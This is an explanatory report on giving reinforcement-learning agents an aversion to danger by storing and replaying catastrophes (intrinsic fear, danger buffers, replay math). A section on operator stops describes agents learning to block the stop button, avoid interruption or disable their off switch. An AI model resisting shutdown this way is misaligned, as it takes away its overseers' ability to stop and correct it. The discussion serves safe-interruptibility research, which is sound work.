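# Storing and rehearsing catastrophic experiences to give reinforcement-learning agents an aversion to danger

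## Why learning agents forget disasters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and control systems. Learning this way is risky when some of the errors are disasters. An agent that has learned to avoid a disaster can also forget how to avoid it, because once it behaves safely it stops producing examples of the disaster to learn from. Several methods try to prevent this by keeping past failures in a separate memory, rehearsing them, and using them to penalize situations that resemble the run-up to a failure. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) proposed the best-known version, called intrinsic fear.

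### How an agent learns what its actions are worth

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s (such as a robot's position), takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and arrives in a new state s′. "Markov" means that the probability of each possible new state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A good policy collects as much reward as possible over time, where a reward k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k so that later rewards count for less. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1.

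The Q-function, written Q(s, a), gives the total discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knew it exactly would only have to pick the action with the highest value. Q-learning estimates it from experience. After each step the agent computes a target, which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action open to it next, and moves its old estimate part of the way towards that target:

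Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the possible next actions a′, and η, the learning rate, sets how far each update goes.

Suppose a robot at the top of a staircase has an estimate of 2.0 for going forward and 0.5 for turning back, and η is 0.1. It goes forward, falls, and receives a reward of −10. The fall ends the episode, so the target is just the reward, −10. The new estimate for going forward is 2.0 + 0.1 × (−10 − 2.0) = 0.8. That is still more than 0.5, so the robot goes forward again on its next visit. A second fall lowers the estimate to 0.8 + 0.1 × (−10 − 0.8) = −0.28, and from then on turning back has the higher estimate.

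An agent that always took the best-looking action would never discover that some neglected action was better, so it also has to explore. Usually, it acts at random with a small probability ε and takes the best-looking action otherwise.

The estimates described so far could be stored in a table, with one entry for each pair of state and action, but a camera image has far too many possible values for that. The deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an estimate for every action. Each update adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between estimate and target. Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018) explain in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* that successive moments of experience resemble one another, so a network that trains on them in order fits the recent ones too closely. To avoid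 this, the DQN stores every transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. When the buffer is full, each new transition normally replaces the oldest one.

### Why a table keeps what a network can lose

In a table, each estimate has its own cell, so nothing the robot does in the kitchen changes the estimate for going forward at the stairs. It stays at −0.28 until the robot tries the stairs again. Lipton and colleagues write that a tabular agent never forgets what it has learned about its environment, even as its policy changes. This holds only while the environment stays the same, because a change can make the stored estimates wrong. Kaplanis and colleagues trained a tabular agent on a ten-by-ten grid and moved the reward between opposite corners every 10,000 episodes, and the agent had to relearn its route after each move.

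Each weight in a neural network contributes to the estimates for many states, so the network can produce sensible values for states it has never met. But this also means a training step on kitchen data can shift the estimate at the stairs. If the shift is in the wrong direction, the next few updates correct it as long as the training data still contain falls, but without them nothing does. This is called catastrophic forgetting, which Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) describe in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* as new experience overwriting previous experience. "Catastrophic" refers to the forgetting rather than to what is forgotten, so the term also applies when a network forgets how to play a harmless game.

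Forgetting is worse in reinforcement learning because the agent generates its own training data. Once it learns a safe policy, it rarely runs into catastrophes, so its new data contains few examples of them. Training on that data produces a policy that runs into catastrophes again, and those new failures make the policy safe for a while. Lipton and colleagues call this cycle the Sisyphean curse, after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must forever push a boulder up a hill and watch it roll back down. Their example is a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to keep avoiding them.

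A replay buffer delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it. A buffer that holds the latest million transitions discards a fall after a million steps. Keeping every transition is only a partial fix, because failures make up a shrinking share of the buffer as it grows. If 500 of a million stored transitions are failures, a random batch of 32 contains one about every 60 updates. After a hundred million steps without another failure, it contains one about every 6,000 updates.

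In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each, starting with perpendicular spaces. PPO, a common algorithm that discards its data after each round of updates, lost most of its skill at perpendicular parking as soon as the task changed. SAC, which trains from a replay buffer of the latest million transitions, kept the skill until about step 1.25 million, when roughly half of the perpendicular-parking data had left the buffer. When the four tasks were mixed together instead, the same agents reached about the success rates they had achieved on each task alone, so the networks could hold all four skills and had lost one because its data was gone.

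### Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole

In this report, a catastrophe is an outcome that the designers say a good policy should reach rarely or never, and that a sensor or a person can recognise once it has happened. For a car, an impact sensor is enough. A danger state is a state from which a catastrophe can follow within a few steps.

Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the curse. The state is a single number between 0 and 1, the player's position on a hill that slopes upward to the right. Each episode starts at a position drawn uniformly from 0.25 to 0.75. At each step, the player chooses left or right and moves 0.01 in that direction, plus random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The reward at every step equals her position. If a move would carry her above 1 or below 0, she falls off and the episode ends. Falling carries no separate penalty,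 but she loses all the reward she would otherwise have collected.

The obvious solution is for the player to go right below some threshold near the top and left above it. Even with the noise, she has time to react. At position 0.99, moving right ends in a fall half the time, while moving left does so only about 2 percent of the time.

A plain DQN quickly found a near-optimal threshold, but then began to oscillate between a reasonable threshold and a policy of always moving right. In repeated runs, all the networks soon reached a constant rate of falls per turn, which further training did not reduce. This happened both when the DQN learned from each experience as it arrived and when it trained from a replay buffer. The layout of the game suggests that the policy drifts to the right because moving right is the better action over nearly the whole hill, and a network that trains on few falls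 tends to extend that pattern to the edge.

The DQN did no better on Cart-Pole, which is a standard exercise rather than a contrived game. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and fails if the pole falls or the cart runs off either end of the track. A perfect policy never fails, but the DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes, and their rate again settled at a constant level.

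Something other than forgetting could explain these counts. Q-learning is an off-policy method, meaning that it learns the value of one policy (always take the best action) from data gathered by another. Such methods are known to be at risk of instability when used with a neural network. Lipton and colleagues therefore also ran a version based on expected SARSA, an on-policy method whose target averages over the actions the current policy would take. This version had the same problem in both games, so off-policy learning alone cannot explain it, though other kinds of instability remain possible.

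Kaplanis and colleagues explain in more detail how a single task can produce forgetting. They trained agents on Cart-Pole without a replay buffer, and none of their ordinary agents kept a consistently good policy. A good policy keeps the pole upright, so the agent spends its time in a narrow range of states and begins to overwrite its estimates for a steeply tilted pole. Eventually an update leads to a wrong push, the pole tilts further than it has for a long while, and the agent no longer has usable estimates for that angle. Training on these unfamiliar states may then destabilize the policy further.

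Continued exploration keeps some tilted poles in the data, but it did not solve the problem when the researchers tried it, and it could even make learning less stable. They suspect that random actions merely push the agent into the forgotten states sooner, or that a finely balanced task needs many examples of good play and tolerates few random actions. In a different game, where the agent catches fruit falling from random places, the same ordinary agents learned a good policy and kept it, perhaps because good play there still takes the agent through much of the state space. If so, the agents most prone to forgetting are those whose safe behaviour keeps them in the smallest part of the state space, and these include many machines that people would want to be safe.

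The pattern also appears outside these small games. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) describes an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps. The paper gives forgetting as the likely reason, since crashes had become rarer as the policy improved, but does not test that explanation separately.

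### Forgetting or random exploration?

An agent that occasionally acts at random will occasionally do something disastrous, however well it has learned. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) reports the cleanest early test of whether these random actions, rather than forgetting, explain the failures that persist late in training.

They used the Atari game Pong and counted it as a catastrophe if the agent's paddle went close to the bottom of the screen. A person watched the agent for about four hours and blocked every move that would have caused a catastrophe. A classifier trained on those decisions then took over the blocking. The agent received a penalty for each attempt, but the catastrophe itself never happened. For comparison, they trained another agent with penalties but stopped blocking its moves after an initial supervised period. Its penalty exceeded the best score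 that any agent achieved in the game by 46 points, so no gain could make a catastrophe worthwhile. This agent learned to avoid most catastrophes, but its catastrophe rate appeared to settle at a low level above zero.

To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked agent still attempted a catastrophe after it had mastered the game. The agent used A3C, an algorithm whose network gives each action a probability and which normally samples from those probabilities. The researchers could make the agent deterministic by having it always take the most probable action, and could stop it learning by setting the learning rate to zero. The table shows attempted catastrophes per episode for the four combinations of these settings, with standard errors in brackets.

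| | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic policy | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Deterministic policy | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

Random draws alone can't explain the attempts, because the catastrophic action was sometimes the network's most probable one. With learning still on, an agent that always took its most probable action made 0.079 attempts per episode, compared with 0.012 for the agent that chose actions at random according to their probabilities. It is less clear why the deterministic agent's rate was so much higher. When its most probable action is catastrophic, it probably repeats that action every time it reaches the same position, while a stochastic agent does so only some of the time.

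A deterministic agent with a frozen network attempted no catastrophes. It had therefore learned to avoid them, and forgot only when training continued. With learning turned off, the stochastic agent still attempted catastrophes at a rate of 0.003, compared with 0.012 when it was learning, so chance accounts for about a quarter of the ordinary rate. These two rates are only a little over two standard errors apart, whereas the difference between the deterministic agents is much clearer.

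Direct inspection of the network supported the same conclusion. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 0.3. At 0.3, the agent will soon try the action again.

The test establishes that continued training damages the agent's avoidance of danger. It does not quite establish the Sisyphean account, in which the damage comes from failures dropping out of the data, because ordinary noise in the updates could cause some of the same damage. The result is also not specific to DQNs, since A3C learns from fresh experience and has no replay buffer to go stale.

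### Whether newer agents still forget

These results come from small networks and older algorithms that researchers have since improved on. Work from 2025 and 2026 indicates that the problem persists, though the kind of forgetting measured in the newer experiments qualifies that conclusion.

The closest modern parallel to the Sisyphean cycle is in language models. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn by reinforcement on a fixed set of logic, mathematics and coding problems. The task stays the same, but the model's own progress changes which problems and answers it learns from. To isolate that effect, they collected the successful answers from a reinforcement-learning run and trained fresh copies of the starting model on them, either in their original order or shuffled. In all six combinations of model and subject, the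 copy trained in the original order lost more of what it had gained during training. The gap was widest for a Llama model trained on coding. On the average problem, it ended 12.4 percentage points below its best with the original order, and 4.3 points below with shuffling. Mixing earlier successful answers back into the ordered training reduced the loss in every case.

Only the order of the data differed, so this test had a control that the Pong test lacked. It measured problem-solving ability, though, so it is not direct evidence about safety.

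Most of the recent evidence that agents forget safe behaviour comes from agents that move on to a new task. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained agents to cross a small frozen lake without stepping into holes, then retrained them on a lake with the holes in other places. When the agents returned to the original lake, the share of episodes without a fall had dropped from 1.00 to 0.10. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard defence that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier task, raised the figure only to 0.60. The retrained agents still chose safely in 88 percent of the positions where a wrong move was possible. The remaining 12 percent evidently lay on the route, so the average over states can be a misleading measure of safety. In a second game, the agents also stopped choosing safely in a few positions, but they never reached those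 positions and every episode stayed safe.

Anisimov and colleagues found a way to prevent this forgetting by confining all later training to a region of weights that they had certified as safe for the old task. Their method requires a finite world and every unsafe move to be labelled.

Methods designed for safety also forget. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems*, gave simulated running robots a speed limit and removed or restored their legs every million steps. Constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm that enforces a limit on expected harm, mostly kept the robots within the speed limit, but they forgot how to run well in conditions they had met before. An agent trained with elastic weight consolidation forgot less but did not keep to the limit.

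In a larger follow-up, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) found that agents could also forget how to behave safely. A robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. The rule about the mug never changed, yet under constrained policy optimisation violations jumped when the arm moved from the faucet to the button, and again when the same task came up a second time. A variant that combined weight consolidation with a penalty for harm avoided the jumps but completed only 14 percent of its tasks, against 85 percent. Agents trained with other safety methods forgot the rule less drastically, but they too completed few tasks. Coursey and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not solve the problem and suggest, among other things, rehearsing safety-critical states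 from a buffer.

So agents still forget safe behaviour when tasks change, and they still forget abilities even when tasks stay the same. It would take a separate experiment to show that a modern agent repeatedly learns and forgets the same danger in an unchanging environment, as the DQN did in Adventure Seeker. But the conditions that cause this forgetting are all still present, so designers have little reason to assume that a newer algorithm is exempt.

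### The proposed remedy

One way to keep safe experience from displacing an agent's record of failures is to store the failures separately. The intrinsic fear method adds two buffers alongside the ordinary replay buffer: a danger buffer for states that shortly preceded a catastrophe, and a safe buffer for other states. A second network, the danger model, learns from these two buffers to estimate how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe soon. The method multiplies this estimate by a constant and subtracts the result from the DQN's learning target. Safe steps push nothing out of the danger buffer, so the penalty can in principle persist around a cliff edge that the agent has not approached for a million steps. The method requires that catastrophes can be recognised after they happen and that the danger model correctly learns which states precede them.

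Lipton and colleagues were inspired partly by how vividly people remember traumatic events and by how a child learns from a scolding not to run with a knife, which is why they use the word "fear." Here, "fear" is a learned penalty that does not depend on the agent feeling anything. The algorithm multiplies a classifier's output, which is between 0 and 1, by a constant and subtracts the result from a target value.

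## Labelling catastrophes and storing the steps that led to them

Before training starts, designers set the rules for what goes into the danger buffer. They decide which outcomes count as catastrophes, how many of the steps before each one to label as dangerous, and how long to keep the labels, since a label can go out of date.

### Which outcomes count

Intrinsic fear relies on a catastrophe detector, which can be a sensor, a program or a person. The detector only has to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened. In Cart-Pole, it checks for four events: the pole falling to the left or right, and the cart running off the left or right end of the track. Seaquest is an Atari game in which the player moves around under water, shoots fish and has to surface for oxygen. Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life in Seaquest as a catastrophe, although only the third ends the game.

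The method is meant for avoidable catastrophes, which are states that an optimal policy should never visit, as far as the designers can tell in advance. It also rests on the assumption that some good policy never comes within a few steps of such a state. These steps are measured in time, not distance, so a car parked a metre from a wall is far from a collision, while a car speeding towards it from thirty metres away is close to one.

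The assumption matters because the penalty falls on any state that resembles the labelled ones. It doesn't affect good policies that stay away from such states, but it penalizes them when the best results lie close to a catastrophe, as when a pot of gold sits at the top of a cliff. Lipton and colleagues also describe a robot barber that earns more reward for a closer shave, which needs more contact at a steeper angle. A shave slightly closer than the best one causes an injury. The moments before a cut would look much like the moments before a perfect shave, so the danger buffer would fill with states that a good barber has to pass through.

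Labelling states also fails when a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state. Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and one of the controls vents toxic gas. Whenever the agent uses that control, the plant's current state goes into the danger buffer, while near-identical states go into the safe buffer when the agent chooses something else. A classifier that receives only the state can't separate the two groups, because the danger lies in the action. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that their method might fail on problems like this. Recording the action as well would help. Saunders and colleagues did so when they trained their blocking classifier, storing each state with the action the agent proposed and whether the human overseer blocked it.

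Other catastrophes can be avoided, but only long before they happen. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if the agent can still prevent it by changing course just beforehand. In Pong, for example, the paddle can move up just before it enters the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. A lost point often can't be prevented at the last moment, because the agent made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier. If a designer labels the last 20 steps before each lost point, the danger buffer may contain only states in which the agent's choices no longer matter. Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes in their experiments, and they point out that driving involves both kinds.

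Mistakes in the labels can also lead to more catastrophes. In the game Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe, and an early version of their classifier let the agent die at an average rate of 0.002 deaths per frame. They spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its 20,000 training frames and retrained it, after which the rate fell to 0.0001. This is a single before-and-after comparison, and the labels came from a person deciding when to intervene rather than from a detector. But a detector that misses a catastrophe could cause similar harm, especially if the steps before the missed event are stored in the safe buffer.

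### When an operator stops the agent

In Adventure Seeker, an episode ends when the player falls, so a programmer could use the end-of-episode signal to detect catastrophes. This fails in tasks where episodes also end when the agent reaches its goal or runs out of time. The danger model would learn to label the steps leading to the goal as dangerous.

It is harder to decide what to do when a human operator stops the agent. Operators usually step in because something is about to go wrong, so the timing of a stop can indicate danger. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) used this timing to train a robot arm to insert pegs and route cables. An operator took control whenever the arm seemed likely to fail or cause damage, and the training method subtracted a small penalty from the reward for the three steps before the takeover. It applied the penalty only for the first two takeovers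 in each episode, so that the penalties would not outweigh the reward for the task. On the easier peg task, the arm reached 100 percent success within 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it had reached 92 percent when training stopped after 30 minutes, and it still needed regular help.

However, an agent that loses reward whenever someone stops it may learn to prevent the stop. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it back inside. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot has more incentive to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

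A robot could also interfere with the stop button itself. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes how this might begin by accident. While exploring at random, a robot happens to block the operator's way to the button. That trial lasts longer and earns more reward, so the robot learns to choose actions that block the button. This can happen even if the robot has no model of what the button does and cannot sense it. The paper also explains why simple remedies fall short. Switching off learning when the robot is stopped doesn't help if the trial ends there, because an interrupted trial still earns less than a full one. Compensating the robot for lost reward requires someone to work out the right amount and credit it to the right states.

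Q-learning has some built-in protection against interruptions distorting what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a policy that the operator temporarily imposes on the agent, not as part of the task. They call an agent safely interruptible when it still learns the policy that would be optimal if nobody interrupted it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property in a finite environment that the agent explores thoroughly, because its target uses the best next action, regardless of which action the operator forces on the agent. Sarsa lacks the property because its target uses the action that actually came next, but a small change to the algorithm makes it safely interruptible.

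In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) found the same difference in neural-network agents. To reach its goal, an agent had to cross a tile that had a 50% chance of trapping it for the rest of the episode. It could switch off the trap by taking a longer route over a button. A2C, an on-policy relative of A3C, learned to use the button, while Rainbow, an improved version of the DQN, did not. This result depended on Rainbow learning from the action actually carried out, rather than the one it had proposed, when the trap overrode its choice.

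Counting stops as catastrophes would undo this protection. The proof shows that interruptions don't keep Q-learning from finding the best policy for a given reward, but the intrinsic fear penalty changes what the agent learns to maximise. If stops count as catastrophes, the best policy under the new target may be to avoid being stopped, and Q-learning would tend towards that policy. The agent could then learn to disable its off switch. Recording a stop as the end of an episode can have a similar effect even without a penalty, because the target for the final step then includes no future reward.

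An agent can also avoid emergency stops by not doing its task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) simulated a lunar lander with an emergency stop that triggered when it descended too fast near the ground. A lander trained only to avoid stops stayed away from the ground altogether. A second method also kept the new policy close to an earlier one that contained some knowledge of the task, and its lander learned to land. The landers received no reward for landing, whereas an agent with intrinsic fear still earns its ordinary reward. Such an agent would therefore be less likely to hover, as long as the fear penalty is small enough.

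Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting every interrupted episode is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For example, if operators usually step in when a robot gets into trouble on a ramp, deleting those episodes leaves mainly successful trips and makes the ramp look safe. A more careful approach is to keep the data but separate the agent's choices from the operator's. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) applies this idea to drones. A simulated supervisor takes over at random times during training. The method leaves those steps out of the policy update but still uses the supervisor's actions to train the drone's estimate of future reward.

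A designer using intrinsic fear can record why each episode ended and send an interrupted run to the danger buffer only if a later review finds a real hazard, such as a person in the path of the arm. The labels should then cover the steps that led to the hazard, whether or not anyone pressed the button. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because hazards and stops tend to occur together and the danger model may still learn to associate signs of an approaching operator with danger.

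### How far back to label

When the detector detects a catastrophe, the agent labels the last few states before it as dangerous. The fear radius, k_r, is the number of steps back that the labels go. Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 5 in Adventure Seeker, where the player needs only a few steps' notice to turn around. Five steps to the right cover about a twentieth of the hill.

In Cart-Pole, Lipton and colleagues also began with a short radius, evidently 5. Some runs went well, with a few hundred catastrophes over millions of steps, while others failed. In the failed runs, the danger model gave a probability above 0.5 for exactly the last five moves before a catastrophe, when it was already too late to save the pole. In the more successful runs, its outputs were often between 0.1 and 0.5. They suspected that these intermediate scores helped by distinguishing mild danger from imminent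 danger, so they raised the radius to 20. Similar states could then appear in both buffers, which makes the model more likely to give them intermediate scores.

The agents with a radius of 20 had far fewer catastrophes than a plain DQN, but Lipton and colleagues give no side-by-side figures for the two radii. They based their explanation on inspecting runs rather than on a controlled test. Still, it is plausible that a warning can't help the agent avoid a catastrophe if it begins only after the last chance to recover.

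A radius can also be too large. Early in training, every Cart-Pole episode lasted fewer than 20 steps, so a radius of 20 put every state into the danger buffer, including the upright poles at the start. The danger model had no safe examples to train on, and training diverged. Lipton and colleagues responded by phasing in the penalty over the first million steps. By then the agent had survived long enough to reach some safe states, although the early labels were still in the buffer.

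Suppose an agent passes through 30 states in an episode and its action in state 30 causes a catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues describe labelling the last k_r states as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe, but their pseudocode also labels the state just before those k_r states as dangerous.

| Fear radius | Version of the rule | Danger buffer | Safe buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Description | States 11 to 30 | States 1 to 10 |
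| 20 | Pseudocode | States 10 to 30 | States 1 to 9 |
| 5 | Description | States 26 to 30 | States 1 to 25 |
| 5 | Pseudocode | States 25 to 30 | States 1 to 24 |

One extra state hardly matters, but the description and the pseudocode can also be read as disagreeing about when to store safe states, which matters more. In the description, both buffers fill only when a catastrophe occurs, so an episode without one adds nothing to either. A programmer could also take the pseudocode to mean that safe states are stored during ordinary steps. Under the description's rule, an agent that stops failing also stops collecting safe examples, so its safe buffer never includes the states it visits once it is skilled. A simple remedy is to hold each state in a queue and move it to the safe buffer once k_r further steps have passed without a catastrophe. In the 30-state episode with a radius of 20, this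 labels states 1 to 10 as safe, just as the description does.

In a new task, the time needed to recover sets a lower limit on the radius. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour takes about two seconds to stop under hard braking. If the agent makes ten decisions a second, a radius below 20 labels only states in which braking alone would come too late. If the designers later double the decision rate, they must also double the radius to cover the same two seconds.

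When a catastrophe is detected late, fewer of the steps before it are labelled. If a sensor reports a collision three steps late and nobody corrects for the delay, a radius of 5 covers only two steps before the impact, and the other three labels fall on its aftermath. Pronovost and colleagues found a related effect when they delayed their simulated emergency stops by a fixed number of steps. The method that learned only from the stops performed worse, because it became harder to tell which earlier action had caused each stop.

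A designer can also replace the sharp boundary with a gradual one. Iavorskaia and colleagues penalized the three steps before a takeover by 0.018, 0.03 and 0.05, with the largest penalty on the last step. At seven decisions a second, these steps cover less than half a second. They reasoned that earlier steps are less certain to have contributed to the problem. The declining penalty directly builds in the gradation that Lipton and colleagues obtained indirectly through overlapping labels. Iavorskaia and colleagues tested removing the whole penalty but didn't compare it with a flat one, so their experiment doesn't establish whether the gradual decline helps.

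### What to keep, and for how long

Lipton and colleagues store single states in the danger and safe buffers. This is enough for a classifier that scores states, but it leaves out what the agent did next and how many steps remained before the catastrophe. Without the step count, nobody can relabel the old entries if the radius later turns out to be too short. Storing the whole run-up as a sequence of transitions avoids this and also lets the agent replay the failure in its ordinary Q-learning updates. In a simulator, storing the start of each failed episode can also be useful, because the agent can then try it again. Methods that use stored failures to correct cost estimates or to choose actions directly need additional kinds of records.

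The memory needed depends mainly on how large each state is. Suppose an agent has 5,000 catastrophes and stores 20 states from each. In Cart-Pole, where a state is four numbers, those 100,000 states take up a couple of megabytes. One of the agents that Saunders and colleagues trained took four 84-by-84-pixel frames as input. At one byte per pixel, 100,000 such inputs take up about 2.8 gigabytes. The safe buffer can grow much larger, because a competent agent produces safe states all the time.

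When the danger buffer is full, deleting the oldest entry to make room for a new one can bring back the problem the buffer was meant to solve, because new failures push out old ones. With room for 10,000 states and a radius of 20, the buffer holds the run-ups to 500 catastrophes. If the next 500 are all falling poles, it no longer contains any example of a cart running off the track. Reserving part of the buffer for each type of catastrophe prevents this, if the detector records the type.

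Keeping everything forever has a different drawback, because old labels can become wrong as the agent improves. Whether a state is dangerous depends partly on what the agent does next, so each label reflects the policy that produced it. Suppose a beginner at Cart-Pole drops the pole every time it tilts by eight degrees, and the danger buffer fills with eight-degree tilts. A skilled agent may be able to recover from the same tilt, but the old labels still mark it as dangerous. The penalty steers the agent away from a state it could handle, so it collects little new evidence that the state is now safe.

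Dangerous states can also be labelled safe. When a car enters a bend slowly, the states it passes through are labelled safe, but if the danger model does not receive speed as an input, the same views of the road may precede a crash under a later policy that drives faster. Saunders and colleagues faced a similar problem because the inputs to their blocking classifier changed as the agent learned. They suggested bringing the human overseer back for further rounds of labelling when this happens.

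Lipton and colleagues trained their danger model on states from the entire training period, so its scores reflect many policies, from the first random ones to the latest. They considered defining danger by the worst possible policy, which would give the labels a fixed meaning, but they got better results with a wider radius than that definition would suggest. They report no comparison between permanent and refreshed buffers.

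It therefore makes sense to store each entry's date or the version of the policy that produced it. In a simulator, the designers can restart the current agent from old danger states and check whether it still fails. If it recovers reliably, they can relabel the state or give it less weight. They should repeat the check as training continues, because forgetting can make the state dangerous again. Such tests may be too risky with a physical robot, where it is safer to keep an old warning about a serious accident even if it makes the robot overly cautious.

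## Replaying stored failures more often

The simplest way to use stored failures is to replay them during ordinary Q-learning more often than they would otherwise come up. The agent applies its usual update to them, with no second network or added penalty.

Replaying stored failures more often is harmless when the agent keeps its value estimates in a table and the same action always has the same result. When results depend partly on chance, it can teach the agent the wrong probabilities. With neural networks, two early attempts produced little or no benefit.

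### Ways of drawing from the memory

Uniform sampling gives every stored transition the same chance of being replayed, so failures make up a smaller share of the training data as safe steps accumulate.

Prioritised experience replay draws surprising transitions more often, measuring surprise by the temporal-difference error, the gap between the agent's estimate and the target. *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026) uses a common version of the rule, in which the chance of drawing a transition is proportional to the size of its error raised to a power α. A tiny constant added to the size of the error keeps every chance above zero. Setting α to 0 gives uniform sampling. The first fall in the staircase example has an error of 12, so with α at 0.6 the agent draws it about 18 times as often as a transition with an error of 0.1.

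This gives only limited protection against forgetting, because the agent recalculates a transition's error only when it draws that transition. Once the network predicts the fall well, the recorded error is small, and it stays small even if later training on other data ruins the prediction. The fall then has a low priority when the agent needs to see it again.

Split-buffer sampling reserves a fixed part of each batch for failures. Suppose each batch of 32 contains 4 transitions from a store of 500 failures and 28 from a buffer of a million ordinary transitions. Every update then includes failures, however long the agent has gone without a new one. But each failure is replayed once every 125 updates on average, and each ordinary transition about once every 36,000. Because each failure is replayed almost 300 times as often as an ordinary transition, the network may memorise those 500 cases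 instead of learning what they have in common.

### Restoring a fact or changing the odds

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. The risky one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and −50 with probability 0.01, so its average reward is 0.49. The safe one always gives 0.3. An agent that learns from fresh experience will settle on the risky action.

Now let a share u of the risky action's updates be replays of the loss. The learned value becomes

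(1 − u) × 0.49 + u × (−50) = 0.49 − 50.49u

| Share of updates that replay the loss | Learned value of the risky action | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | Risky |
| 0.1% | 0.44 | Risky |
| 0.4% | 0.29 | Safe |
| 1% | −0.01 | Safe |
| 10% | −4.56 | Safe |

The choice flips when u passes about 0.4 percent, where the agent acts as if the loss came up 1.4 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. A designer might want that much caution, but could get the same choice by raising the loss in the reward function from 50 to about 69. Anyone who read the reward function would see that change, whereas a replay rate looks like a technical setting.

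If the risky action always gave a reward of −50, the replays and the fresh experience would have the same target, and the learned value would be −50 however often the failures were replayed. Oversampling can then speed up learning, or repair an estimate that other training has damaged, without changing the final value. De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018) similarly say in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control* that an agent can replay some experiences more than others without correction, as long as the sample still represents the true transitions and rewards. That condition fails when the agent replays rare outcomes more often because they are surprising.

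It isn't always obvious which case applies. A car that brakes on a cold road sometimes stops and sometimes slides. If its sensors can't detect ice, the outcome looks random to the agent even though the physics is deterministic. Oversampling the slides will then make braking look worse on dry roads too.

### What Q-learning converges to

Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, worked out the general case for tabular Q-learning and proposed using the distortion on purpose. Each update in their algorithm uses a replayed transition with probability v and a new step in the environment otherwise. Let q(s′, r | s, a) be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r. Let w(s, a, s′, r) be the probability that a replay picks that transition, and W(s, a) the sum of w over all outcomes of that state and action.

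They proved that if the replay probabilities w settle down over time, the estimates converge to the exact solution of an altered decision process. Its transition probabilities and average rewards are

p̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ_r [ (1 − v) q(s′, r | s, a) + v w(s, a, s′, r) ] / [ (1 − v) + v W(s, a) ]

R̃(s, a, s′) = Σ_r r [ (1 − v) q(s′, r | s, a) + v w(s, a, s′, r) ] / Σ_r [ (1 − v) q(s′, r | s, a) + v w(s, a, s′, r) ]

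Both are mixtures of what really happens and what is replayed. Replaying an action changes neither if the replays contain its outcomes in their true proportions, or if the action has only one possible outcome.

The proof treats each update as a noisy step of a mapping that shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous value, where γ is the discount factor. Such a mapping leaves exactly one set of estimates unchanged. As the replay probabilities settle, that set settles too, and the agent's estimates converge to it. The theorem also requires that the agent keep trying every action, and that the learning rate fall slowly enough to overcome early errors but fast enough to average out the noise.

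Their replay scheme for safety multiplies three factors. The first is the variance of the immediate reward for a state and action, as a fraction of the total over all states and actions. The agent therefore mostly replays actions with unpredictable rewards, and never replays an action whose reward doesn't vary. The second factor is proportional to e^(−βr), which favours the worst rewards seen for that action. The third divides the probability equally among the next states seen with that reward.

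In the example above, only the risky action has a variable reward, so it gets all the replays. With a large β, nearly all of those replays are losses. Szlak and Shamir's condition for the choice to change then reduces to 0.19 < 50.49v, which gives the same threshold of about 0.4 percent.

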